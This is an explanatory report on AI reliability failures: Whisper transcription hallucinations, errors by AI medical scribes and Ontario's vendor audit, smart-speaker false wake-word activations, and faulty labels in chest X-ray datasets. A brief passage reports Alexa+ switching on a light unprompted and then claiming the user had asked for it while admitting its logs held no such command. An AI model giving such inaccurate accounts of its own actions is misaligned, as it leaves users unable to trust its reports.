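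They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added instructions for combining softened butter in a mixing bowl. Another described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any invented text that was the same both times.

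Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and invented names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. Another 8% had what they call false authority, such as web links or thanks to viewers. Counting "Thank you for watching!" as harmful seems too broad, since most readers would recognise it as a mistake in an interview. Without that group, at least 30% still contained something harmful, and a reader could mistake an invented illness for something the speaker said.

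Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from people without it. The gap remained when the researchers matched the two groups on age, education and other characteristics. Pauses are a likely reason. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. In a statistical model, pauses and the number of words both predicted hallucinations, while the evidence for a separate effect of aphasia was weak.

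When the researchers reran the 187 segments through Whisper in December 2023, it hallucinated on only 12. Chance can't explain much of that fall, since Whisper had hallucinated in 312 of 374 earlier runs of the same segments, and the researchers attribute the fall to an update to Whisper. They found no comparable hallucinations from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or two smaller services on these segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favoured the other services, because the researchers had selected segments on which Whisper had hallucinated.

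Newer recognisers from other companies invent text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, tested several on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%, while the paper's own model, trained to account for uncertain audio, did so for 4.5%. A model from the Qwen3-ASR family was the most accurate on American speakers in Ginjala and colleagues' comparison, so accuracy on speech doesn't guarantee a blank transcript for noise.

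### Teaching a recogniser to write nothing

Published hallucination rates for large-v3 on non-speech audio range from about 40% to 100%, partly because researchers count different things. In Zolkepli's test on 42 recordings of room tone, the model wrote words for 61.9% but wrote something, if only a full stop, for all of them. Wang and colleagues counted any output, and 55% of their clips came out as "so". The rate also depends on the length of the clip. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same recordings, the rate was 52% at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty.

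One remedy is a voice-activity detector, which removes stretches without speech before the recogniser runs. Others change the decoding, delete known stock phrases afterwards, or retrain the model. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjust the numbers inside the network as it processes the audio. All the results below are for large-v3. The tests differ too much to compare results across studies.

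| Remedy | Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip long silences when decoding | Barański and colleagues | Word error rate on speech with noise before or after it | 104.8% | 39.8% |
| Delete loops and stock phrases | Barański and colleagues | Same | 104.8% | 17.1% |
| Voice-activity detector (Silero) | Barański and colleagues | Same | 104.8% | 8.0% |
| Adjust internal activations | Aparin and colleagues | Non-speech clips with hallucinations | 86.88% | 27.33% |
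| Retrain a small part on noise | Wang and colleagues | City sounds with any text | 99.97% | 15.51% |
| Retrain on noise and on spoken stock phrases | Zolkepli | Real recordings without speech that produced words | 99.9% | 47.8% |

A voice-activity detector takes little compute and can work very well, but its accuracy depends on the kind of noise. Wang and colleagues report that the detector Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds, so many of the others could still reach the recogniser. Deleting stock phrases is difficult when people also say them in real speech. Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off their list of phrases to delete for this reason, although it was the most common hallucination. To reduce repetition, OpenAI uses a decoding method that considers five candidate transcripts at once, but Barański and colleagues found that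 this produced more hallucinations than considering one.

"Write nothing" can easily become a bad training objective. Wang and colleagues retrained Whisper's whole decoder on noise paired with blank transcripts. Hallucinations on city sounds fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on audiobooks rose to 100%, making the model useless for speech. They then retrained only the three of the decoder's 20 attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier information to use) that contributed most to hallucinations. This gave the result in the table and raised the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

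But tests on audiobooks may not reveal all the damage. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. The model wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds. However, when synthetic voices spoke common stock phrases, it recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for the OpenAI model it was based on. It also transcribed nothing in 58% of clips of repeated speech.

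Zolkepli addressed this by training large-v3 on noise with blank transcripts and on correctly transcribed synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Adding these spoken phrases to the training data reduced invented words in 31 of 33 pairs of otherwise identical models and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of room-tone recordings and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%.

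This is the most convincing retraining result because it measures both kinds of failure. But the model still invented words for nearly half the real recordings without speech, and its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%. The spoken phrases used in training and testing came from the same collection of synthetic speech, so the gain for real voices could be smaller.

Zolkepli also argues that Whisper's fault spreads to models trained on its transcripts, because developers first remove the hallucinations, which leaves the new model with hardly any examples where the correct output is blank. This is plausible but may not hold for every such model. Distil-Whisper was trained on filtered Whisper transcripts, yet its developers found that it hallucinated less than Whisper on long recordings, as Wang and colleagues note.

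### When a language model writes the medical note

Schellmann (2024) reported with the Associated Press that hospitals were using tools based on Whisper by 2024. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which records a consultation, transcribes it and has a language model turn the transcript into a structured note. About 40% of UK GPs have said they used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*.

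A scribe can make a recognition error, where the transcript doesn't match what people said, or a summarising error, where the note adds, omits or changes something even though the transcript may be perfect. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a Dutch-speaking clinic, has examples of both. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, which is almost certainly a recognition error because the two sound alike. It also wrote "continue chemotherapy" as advice after a patient said they had had cancer. That looks like a summarising error, since such advice is likely to appear in a note about cancer.

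A good transcript doesn't guarantee a good note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the two separately for six products. One product had an excellent transcript but only a good note, and two had a good transcript but an excellent note. Repeated or missing words in a transcript often don't affect the note, but a language model can add a diagnosis to the note even when the transcript is flawless.

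An AI scribe can also give the doctor a fluent note of something the patient never said by accurately recording an interpreter's mistake. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated consultations in which interpreters made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of these into its notes, including 8 of the 10 that affected the patient's words. The other carried 12, including all 10 of those.

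### Ontario's test of 20 vendors

In 2025 Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency had chosen them. Each vendor had received the same two simulated recordings of consultations and sent back the notes its system produced. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the recordings.

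Every vendor's notes contained errors. Twelve vendors' systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen left out important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These figures count vendors, so they don't mean that 60% of notes in Ontario name the wrong drug. One hard-to-hear drug name in a single recording could have caused all twelve vendors' errors. The audit also doesn't separate recognition errors from summarising errors. A wrong drug name could come from either step, but a referral that nobody mentioned probably came from the language model.

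The scoring formula gave accuracy little weight. Vendors could earn up to 530 points, of which 20 (4%) were for the accuracy of the notes and 159 (30%) for having a presence in Ontario. They needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

A buyer's scoring formula is part of the specification, because it shows vendors what their product has to do. This one gave a local presence about eight times as much weight as an accurate note. Supply Ontario disagreed that accuracy, security and bias controls should carry more weight, arguing that the scored criteria and mandatory requirements were adequate together. But vendors only had to declare that they met the mandatory requirements, which was a poor substitute for testing. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future.

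Even the accuracy test relied on trusting vendors, who produced their notes without anyone watching and could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes. Doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that reliance on vendors' own information was a more important finding than the hallucinations. That seems right, since better software would fix the errors in one test, but the purchasing process would still be unable to detect errors. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools available up to summer 2025 and that the technology is changing quickly.

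### Errors in real consultations

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began investigating AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several of the cases Healthwatch collected. One patient's test result was "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe left out "null", so her record indicated that she had the damage. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. Patients often noticed such errors themselves.

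These cases show that errors reach patients' records, but not how often, because Healthwatch collected complaints and did not have the total number of consultations. The error rate may also vary widely between the 27 scribes in use in England. *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools* (Pickover, 2026) reports that Healthwatch called on regulators in July 2026 to set best-practice standards.

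*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes, and assessed 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had misattributed real information or wrongly included it. The doctors rated most errors mild or moderate, but 5.3% of the drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these drafts wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

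If the same share applied to all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained a potentially serious error. This is a rough figure, because the doctors had volunteered for the trial and assessed fewer notes than the researchers had asked for. They also worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they couldn't have checked details they had forgotten. Some studies report hallucination rates of only 1% to 3%, but *Beyond human ears* points out that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions.

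### Time saved and errors caught

Scribes do have advantages. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that American doctors spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients. It cites a review of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, although results varied widely and most of the studies were of low quality. A study at several sites found only modest time savings. Doctors at the cardiology clinic saved more, spending about 30% less time on documentation per visit, and could look at their patients instead of a keyboard.

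Taylor and colleagues measured errors in drafts, which doctors are supposed to correct before signing. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as somebody checked every note. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance, finds that the guidance also relies mainly on clinicians to verify the notes. It warns that this safeguard is unstable because people tend to trust automated output.

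Human involvement may improve the notes. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians drafted together with AI. But an approval rate doesn't show how many errors the clinicians caught. Omissions are probably harder to catch than errors that appear on the page, such as a misheard drug name, because a reader has to remember the consultation to notice that a symptom is missing. Omissions were also the most common error at UC Davis.

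The UC Davis doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in their drafts. Editing data existed for 960 drafts, and the doctors left 14.9% of these unchanged. An unchanged draft may have needed no correction, since about two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported problems. The editing data therefore can't show how many errors the doctors missed.

*From authoring to editing* says that published studies of AI scribes don't establish whether clinicians do this kind of checking or do it well. Researchers could find out by comparing signed notes with recordings of the consultations. Ontario's auditor recommended that scribes require users to confirm they have reviewed each note. That would create a record of who signed, but a doctor can click a button without reading the note.

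## How does a voice assistant decide that it is being addressed?

Unlike an AI scribe, which a doctor switches on, a smart speaker starts without a button press. Its designers want it to act when the user wants it to, so they build a detector that tests whether a sound resembles a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". The speaker can still act when the user doesn't want it to, because people can say the wake word without wanting anything and other words can sound like it.

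### From wake word to command

The detector is a small program on the speaker that checks every sound in the room for the wake word. McClure (2026) explains in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* that Amazon's Echo speakers are always listening for this word but not always recording. When the detector finds a match, the speaker typically sends audio to the company's servers. A larger recogniser there turns the audio into text, and other software interprets the text as a command and carries it out. In the simplest version of this chain, only the detector checks whether anyone is speaking to the device.

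Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, analyzed the software of a first-generation Echo. Its detector gave each sound a score from 0 to 1. The speaker lit up and began sending audio if the score exceeded a threshold of 0.57, and logged a near miss without sending anything if the score was between 0.1 and 0.57. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or in a call, presumably to pick up a user's voice over the speaker's own sound. The lower threshold also made false activations more likely during a phone call.

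### How strict should the detector be?

Suppose a wake-word detector makes one decision a second for 16 hours a day, or 57,600 decisions. If one in 10,000 is a false alarm, the speaker activates by mistake about six times a day. If the household also makes 20 real requests a day and the detector misses 2% of them, nearly a quarter of all activations are false. A stricter threshold might reduce false alarms to one in 100,000 decisions, or about four a week, but miss 10% of real requests, or two a day.

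The two errors can affect different people. The owner has to repeat a missed request, while a false activation can record a visitor. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a visitor never accepted the device's privacy policy. Google has let users adjust the detector's sensitivity since April 2020, but the owner makes that choice, not the visitor.

### What television did to smart speakers

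Dubois and colleagues put seven smart speakers in an insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of television from 12 shows, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the researchers searched the subtitles for the wake word. In the American tests, a speaker running Microsoft's Cortana activated by mistake at 54 different points and Apple's HomePod at 51, or about 0.4 an hour each. The paper's headline figure of 0.95 an hour comes from the worst pairing of device and show, an Echo Dot listening for "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Most false activations lasted a few seconds, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted 10 seconds or more.

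Schönherr and colleagues played 13 audio samples, each 24 hours long, to 11 smart speakers. The samples included television, news, people reading aloud and recorded dinner parties. The researchers replayed each suspected trigger ten times to confirm it. The table shows the results for English wake words.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Hours of audio per trigger | Times someone really said the word |
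|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 | 43 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 | 67 |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 | 9 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 34.7 | 2 |

Many of the triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Six hours of environmental noise triggered nothing, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* activated "Alexa".

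The HomePod's rate was about 13 times as high in Dubois and colleagues' experiment as in this one, probably in part because Dubois and colleagues counted every activation, while Schönherr and colleagues dropped any they couldn't reproduce. Most of the false activations Dubois and colleagues found occurred in fewer than a quarter of their repeated tests. Counting only reproducible triggers helps find faults in a detector, but counting every activation is the better guide to privacy because a family's conversation happens only once.

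Both studies excluded activations where someone had said the wake word. In the newscasts, Schönherr and colleagues found 12 accidental triggers for "Amazon" and 62 cases where someone said the word, 49 times about the company and 13 times about fires in the rainforest. The 62 cases are the clearest specification failures in either experiment, because nobody was talking to a voice assistant, but even a perfect wake-word detector would activate every time.

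Some detectors may already take context into account. The word "computer" appeared 60 times in Dubois and colleagues' subtitles but caused only 12 activations. They take this as a sign that manufacturers try to ignore the word when nobody is addressing the device. The detector could instead have missed the word.

### The message nobody meant to send

In 2018, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a family's private conversation and sent it to an acquaintance in Seattle. According to CBS News' *Amazon*, the acquaintance, who worked for the husband, received an audio file of the couple discussing hardwood floors. He contacted them because he thought someone had hacked their device.

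Android Central's *An Amazon Echo sent someone's private conversation to one of their contacts* (2018) quotes Amazon's explanation, which has four misheard steps.

| Step | What the software required | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The wake word | A word in the conversation that sounded like "Alexa" |
| Request | A command it could carry out | Conversation that it recognised as "send message" |
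| Recipient | A name from the contact list, after it asked "To whom?" aloud | Conversation that it matched to a contact |
| Confirmation | Agreement, after it said the contact's name and "right?" aloud | Conversation that it recognised as "right" |

Every step passed its own check, yet the assistant sent a message that nobody had asked for. A perfect recogniser would have stopped at the first step, so inaccuracy was part of the cause. But Amazon had included a confirmation question because recognisers make mistakes, and it relied on the same recogniser, listening to the same conversation, to detect the answer. The design treated any suitable words after the question as a reply and didn't allow for people who hadn't noticed the question.

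Amazon called the string of events unlikely. If each of the last three steps goes wrong once in 100 times, independently of the others, only one false activation in a million sends a message. But Amazon reported in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If each one activated by mistake once a day, there would be 100 such messages a day. The real rate must be far lower, since few cases became public, but "unlikely" is a weak assurance for a product on this scale. The steps also aren't independent, because people who don't notice the speaker activate will probably keep talking through its questions. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* mentions a man in North Carolina who had reported the year before that his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent.

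Requiring a tap on a phone before sending a recording would have provided independent evidence of what the family wanted. But it would also have prevented users from sending messages with their hands full, and hands-free use is one of the main reasons to have a voice assistant.

### Second checks and their costs

Since May 2017, Amazon had used a more powerful detector on its servers to check the smart speaker's decision, so the word in the Portland conversation had presumably passed both checks. Schönherr and colleagues found that the major companies all used server checks like this. The servers accepted about half of the accidental triggers, depending on the wake word, but Microsoft's accepted only 8 of 197.

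A server can reject a false activation only after the speaker has sent it some audio. The Echo uploaded at least one or two seconds, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. Xiaomi's speaker also appeared to upload sounds that its own check had narrowly rejected, without turning on its light, so that the server could accept them. This would help the speaker catch real requests, but its owner couldn't tell when it was sending audio. Running the server's stronger check on the device avoids the upload but needs a more powerful processor.

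Recognising who is speaking is only a limited help in deciding whether a voice assistant is being addressed. On the smart speakers that Schönherr and colleagues studied, voice profiles personalised the answers but didn't determine whether the device activated, because manufacturers wanted visitors to be able to use it. Responding only to recognised voices would shut out guests and still accept the owner's voice in private conversations, including the one in Portland. Voice profiles are also sensitive data, and Dubois and colleagues note that Illinois requires explicit consent to collect them.

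Amazon also stored acoustic fingerprints of its own advertisements so that its speakers would ignore them, but this works only for audio the company knows about. The Echo had room for 50 fingerprints and sometimes matched the wrong advertisement. It also uploaded the matches, which Schönherr and colleagues warn could reveal what people watch.

Manufacturers can also choose a wake word that resembles fewer common words. To find likely confusions, Schönherr and colleagues used the formula for word error rate, but applied it to single speech sounds and gave each kind of change its own weight:

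distance = (1.46 × S + 1.30 × D + 0.24 × I) / N

The letters mean the same as before, but they count sounds instead of words. "Alexa" has six sounds, so N is 6. "A lesson" drops the "k" (weight 1.30) and adds an "n" (weight 0.24), so its distance is (1.30 + 0.24) / 6, or about 0.26. This leaves out a refinement that weights each sound separately. The low weight for insertions means that an extra sound did little to stop a speaker from activating. With the refined measure, 32 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" activated the speaker, compared with 17 when every change counted equally.

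Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake phrases because saying an extra "hey" takes the user almost no effort. Length alone isn't enough, though, since "Echo" had fewer false triggers than "Hey Cortana" in their test of 50,000 synthesised words. Companies also choose wake words for marketing reasons, which may explain why Amazon offered its own name as one, even though newsreaders say it often.

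### People listening to the recordings

To measure how often its assistant activates by mistake, a company needs someone to check the recordings, which may include conversations that nobody meant to share. Apple called this work "grading". According to MacTech's *iPhone users begin receiving payments from class action lawsuit* (2026), the Guardian reported in 2019 that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

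Siri users sued Apple that August, alleging that it had recorded them without a "Hey Siri" or a button press and shared the recordings with third parties. Some claimed that they had then seen advertisements for things they had talked about. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, and a judge gave final approval in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025). Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. Engadget's *Apple agrees to settle a 2019 Siri privacy lawsuit for $95 million* reports that Apple had admitted in 2019 to not "fully living up to" its ideals. Apple had suspended grading and later resumed it with only its own employees and only for users who opted in. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Apple also agreed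 in the settlement to delete recordings from before October 2019.

Google's case ended similarly. On October 13, 2026, a federal judge approved a $68 million settlement over what the plaintiffs called "False Accepts", in which a device detects a wake word that nobody said and so sends audio to Google. The plaintiffs alleged that Google used such recordings to improve its speech recognition and passed some to outside contractors. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they also alleged that sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm could activate the devices. Google denied all the allegations, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that the court had not decided who was right.

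National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!* (2026) reports about 1.49 million claims. This number doesn't measure how many people Google recorded by mistake, because anyone who had bought one of its devices in the period could claim. Buyers were expected to get $18 to $56 each, and people claiming over recordings $2 to $10. People claiming over recordings had a weaker position because the court had earlier refused to let their claims proceed as a class action.

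### Listening without a wake word

*Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Amazon, describes a classifier that uses the sound of the speech, its transcript and signals from the recogniser to judge whether someone is talking to the device. That judgement is much closer to what the designers want than a test for one word. The classifier could reject false activations. It could also spare users the tedium of repeating the wake word before every request, so that someone who had said "Computer, play music" could then just say "reduce the volume".

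Apple researchers have since used large language models for the same task. In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024), Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues gave the model the user's first request, the follow-up and information about how uncertain the recogniser was. This reduced false alarms by 20% to 40% compared with judging the follow-up alone. They made the comparison at a threshold where the system ignored 10% of real follow-ups, which many users would find annoying.

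Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, tested whether an assistant could do without a wake word. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Combining sound and text lowered it by up to 61% compared with sound alone and up to 39% compared with text alone. These reductions are relative, so a rate of 10% would fall to 3.9% at best. If people near the device spoke 1,000 sentences a day to each other, a 3.9% error rate would still cause 39 false activations a day. Software that judges intent from words also has to transcribe conversations that aren't addressed to it.

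*Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) adds a check after transcription and tests it on interactions an existing system had misjudged. At one threshold, the check restored 70% of the real requests the system had rejected and stopped 40% of the unintended activations it had accepted. The test left out every case the system had judged correctly, so it couldn't measure how many new mistakes the check would introduce.

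The television experiments predate the assistants that are now replacing older ones. Thubron's *Amazon Prime members are being auto-upgraded to Alexa+* reports that Amazon has automatically moved American Prime members to Alexa+, which uses generative AI. Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user* describes one user's complaint that the new assistant turned on a light unprompted. When the user asked why, it said the user had requested it at 8:38 p.m., but also said its routine logs contained no such command. The assistant may have misheard background speech, or the language model may have invented the request, and its explanation isn't reliable evidence for either.

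## What are imaging systems taught to call disease?

Users notice at once when a voice assistant turns on a light that nobody asked for, but when a program calls an X-ray normal, there may be nobody who can tell whether it is right. Developers face the same difficulty when they build the program, because they need an answer for every training image and often have to take it from somewhere other than the image.

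An image classifier receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. The layers of its neural network combine neighbouring values into edges, textures and larger shapes, and the last layer gives a probability for each finding on a fixed list. Training brings these probabilities closer to the image's reference labels, the answers the developers treat as true.

"Pneumonia" is only the name of one of the network's outputs. If someone swapped the "pneumonia" and "hernia" columns in the training data, the network would learn just as well but report hernias as pneumonia. Random labeling errors partly cancel out over thousands of images, but the network learns a consistent error as if it were part of the disease.

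### Where labels come from

| Source | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Words mined from a report | What a radiologist chose to write, as a program interpreted it | Findings the radiologist saw no need to mention |
| One reader | What one expert sees in the image | Cases where another expert would disagree |
| A panel | What most of several experts see | How divided they were |
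| Biopsy | What a pathologist sees in a tissue sample | Patients who had no biopsy, and whether the disease would have done harm |
| Later outcome | What happened to the patient | Disease that appears after follow-up ends, or that treatment prevented |
| The patient's account | Pain or disability | Which part of it comes from the body part in the image |

Developers often mix these sources. *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* used biopsies to define its cancer cases. Its cancer-free cases were patients with no suspicious findings and no diagnosis in the hospital's records over the next 6 to 12 months, so some of them could have had a slow-growing cancer. In *MammoDiff*, a study of mammograms, "malignant" is the radiologist's overall assessment of the examination, which sometimes rests on the patient's history. An image with no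 tumour can therefore be labelled "malignant" when a woman returns for a check after treatment.

*TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, asks developers to document how they produced their labels and why that method suits the intended use. It warns that if doctors have underdiagnosed a group of patients, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate for that group.

### ChestX-ray14 and its labels

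In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released 108,948 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, labelled for eight findings. They soon expanded the collection, which became ChestX-ray14, to 112,120 images and 14 findings. Radiologists would have taken far too long to label that many images by hand, so the team wrote a program that searched the accompanying reports for names of diseases.

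The program also had to recognise when a report ruled a disease out. For example, "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" rules out three findings, but a simple search might connect "clear of" only with the first. Wang and colleagues used the grammar of each sentence to connect such phrases with every finding they ruled out. They tested the program on reports from another collection that people had already coded. About 90% of the findings it listed were correct, and it found 91% of those the coders had listed. The test showed that the program read reports well, but not whether the reports fully described the images.

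In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, examined 50 X-rays for each label and judged the labels by two standards. Under the generous standard, he accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding. The stricter standard was closer to normal clinical practice.

| Label | Correct, generous standard | Correct, clinical standard | Wang and colleagues' test on reports |
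|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Collapsed lung | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The emphysema label failed because the word has two meanings. Emphysema is a lung disease, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin. Oakden-Rayner saw subcutaneous emphysema in 86% of the images with this label. A network that learned the label perfectly would mostly detect air under the skin.

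Most of the other errors probably came from the reports, because even flawless text mining can't recover findings that a radiologist didn't write down. Radiologists write to answer another doctor's question, so they leave out findings that are already known or irrelevant, and a report may say only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray.

Some of the collection's labels also overlapped so much that Oakden-Rayner could find no pattern in their use. Pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration can look alike on an X-ray, and doctors usually need other information, such as whether the patient has a fever, to tell them apart. *CheXpert* (2019), which describes a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, acknowledges that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis but includes it as a label for images that suggest infection.

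The audit had only one reader, who worked from reduced copies in which the heart often appeared plain white. It also checked only whether each image's existing labels were correct, so it couldn't count findings that the labels missed. But many labels failed even under the generous standard, which accepted doubtful ones as correct.

Asking radiologists to label images directly still leaves some ambiguity. For MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays, Stanford radiologists marked each case "normal" or "abnormal" as they read it. By Oakden-Rayner's reading, they marked 92% of the cases with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with worn joints. Members of the Stanford team told him that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. That interpretation was sensible, since the instruction didn't define the word, but it makes MURA poor for teaching a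 network to detect arthritis.

### Newer audits and cleaner labels

Developers still train on labels of this kind. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. Each radiologist agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels in each collection. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15% to 45%. The sample had equal numbers of six labels, so these figures aren't error rates for the whole collections. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. But of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one of them rejected the label, 64 had a written report that supported the correction. The program that turned these reports into labels had often misread phrases that ruled out a disease.

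*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) looked for disease that the labels had missed. The study used 2,160 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, and radiologists had confirmed an enlarged heart in half of them. The published labels identified 14 of those 1,080 cases, or 1.3%. In 95% of the missed cases, the report neither mentioned an enlarged heart nor ruled one out.

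One audit attributes the errors to the program and the other to gaps in the reports. The findings are compatible because Rafferty and Rajan mostly checked images that had a disease label, while Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues counted diseased hearts that had none. MIMIC-CXR's enlarged-heart labels are usually correct. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists agreed with 80% and 95% of them, and 14 of the 16 in the later audit were correct. The 1.3% figure is very low, perhaps partly because the auditors counted more hearts as enlarged than the reporting doctors would have.

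Large language models can fix much of the misreading. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 read 24,434 reports and labeled 18 findings. It agreed with the existing labels 96.4% of the time, but only 79.4% for enlarged lymph nodes, where the old labels sometimes counted any mention of a small node. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 cases about lymph nodes and 72 of 97 about other findings. However, the model was instructed to treat an unmentioned finding as absent, so its labels match the reports better but would still miss most of the enlarged hearts in the Boston audit.

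Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) showed by simulation in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* that even a fairly good labeller can badly distort a classifier's test results. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the labeller finds all of them but also labels 10% of the healthy patients as diseased, which adds 900 false cases. A perfect classifier flags only the 1,000 real cases, so its sensitivity measured against the 1,900 labelled cases appears to be 53%, and a hospital might reject it.

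### One label for treated and untreated patients

A correct label can still combine cases that differ greatly in urgency. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Their main example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. It can kill an untreated patient. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray.

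About 80% of the images labelled as pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 showed a chest drain, and in many of these the lung no longer looked collapsed. The label was defensible because the patients did have the condition, but a hospital would want software to find untreated patients.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a copy of a well-known classifier trained on this collection. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. These last two figures mean that an X-ray without pneumothorax scored higher than a case with a drain 6% of the time, and higher than a case without a drain 23% of the time. The classifier had probably learned to recognise the drains used to treat the condition.

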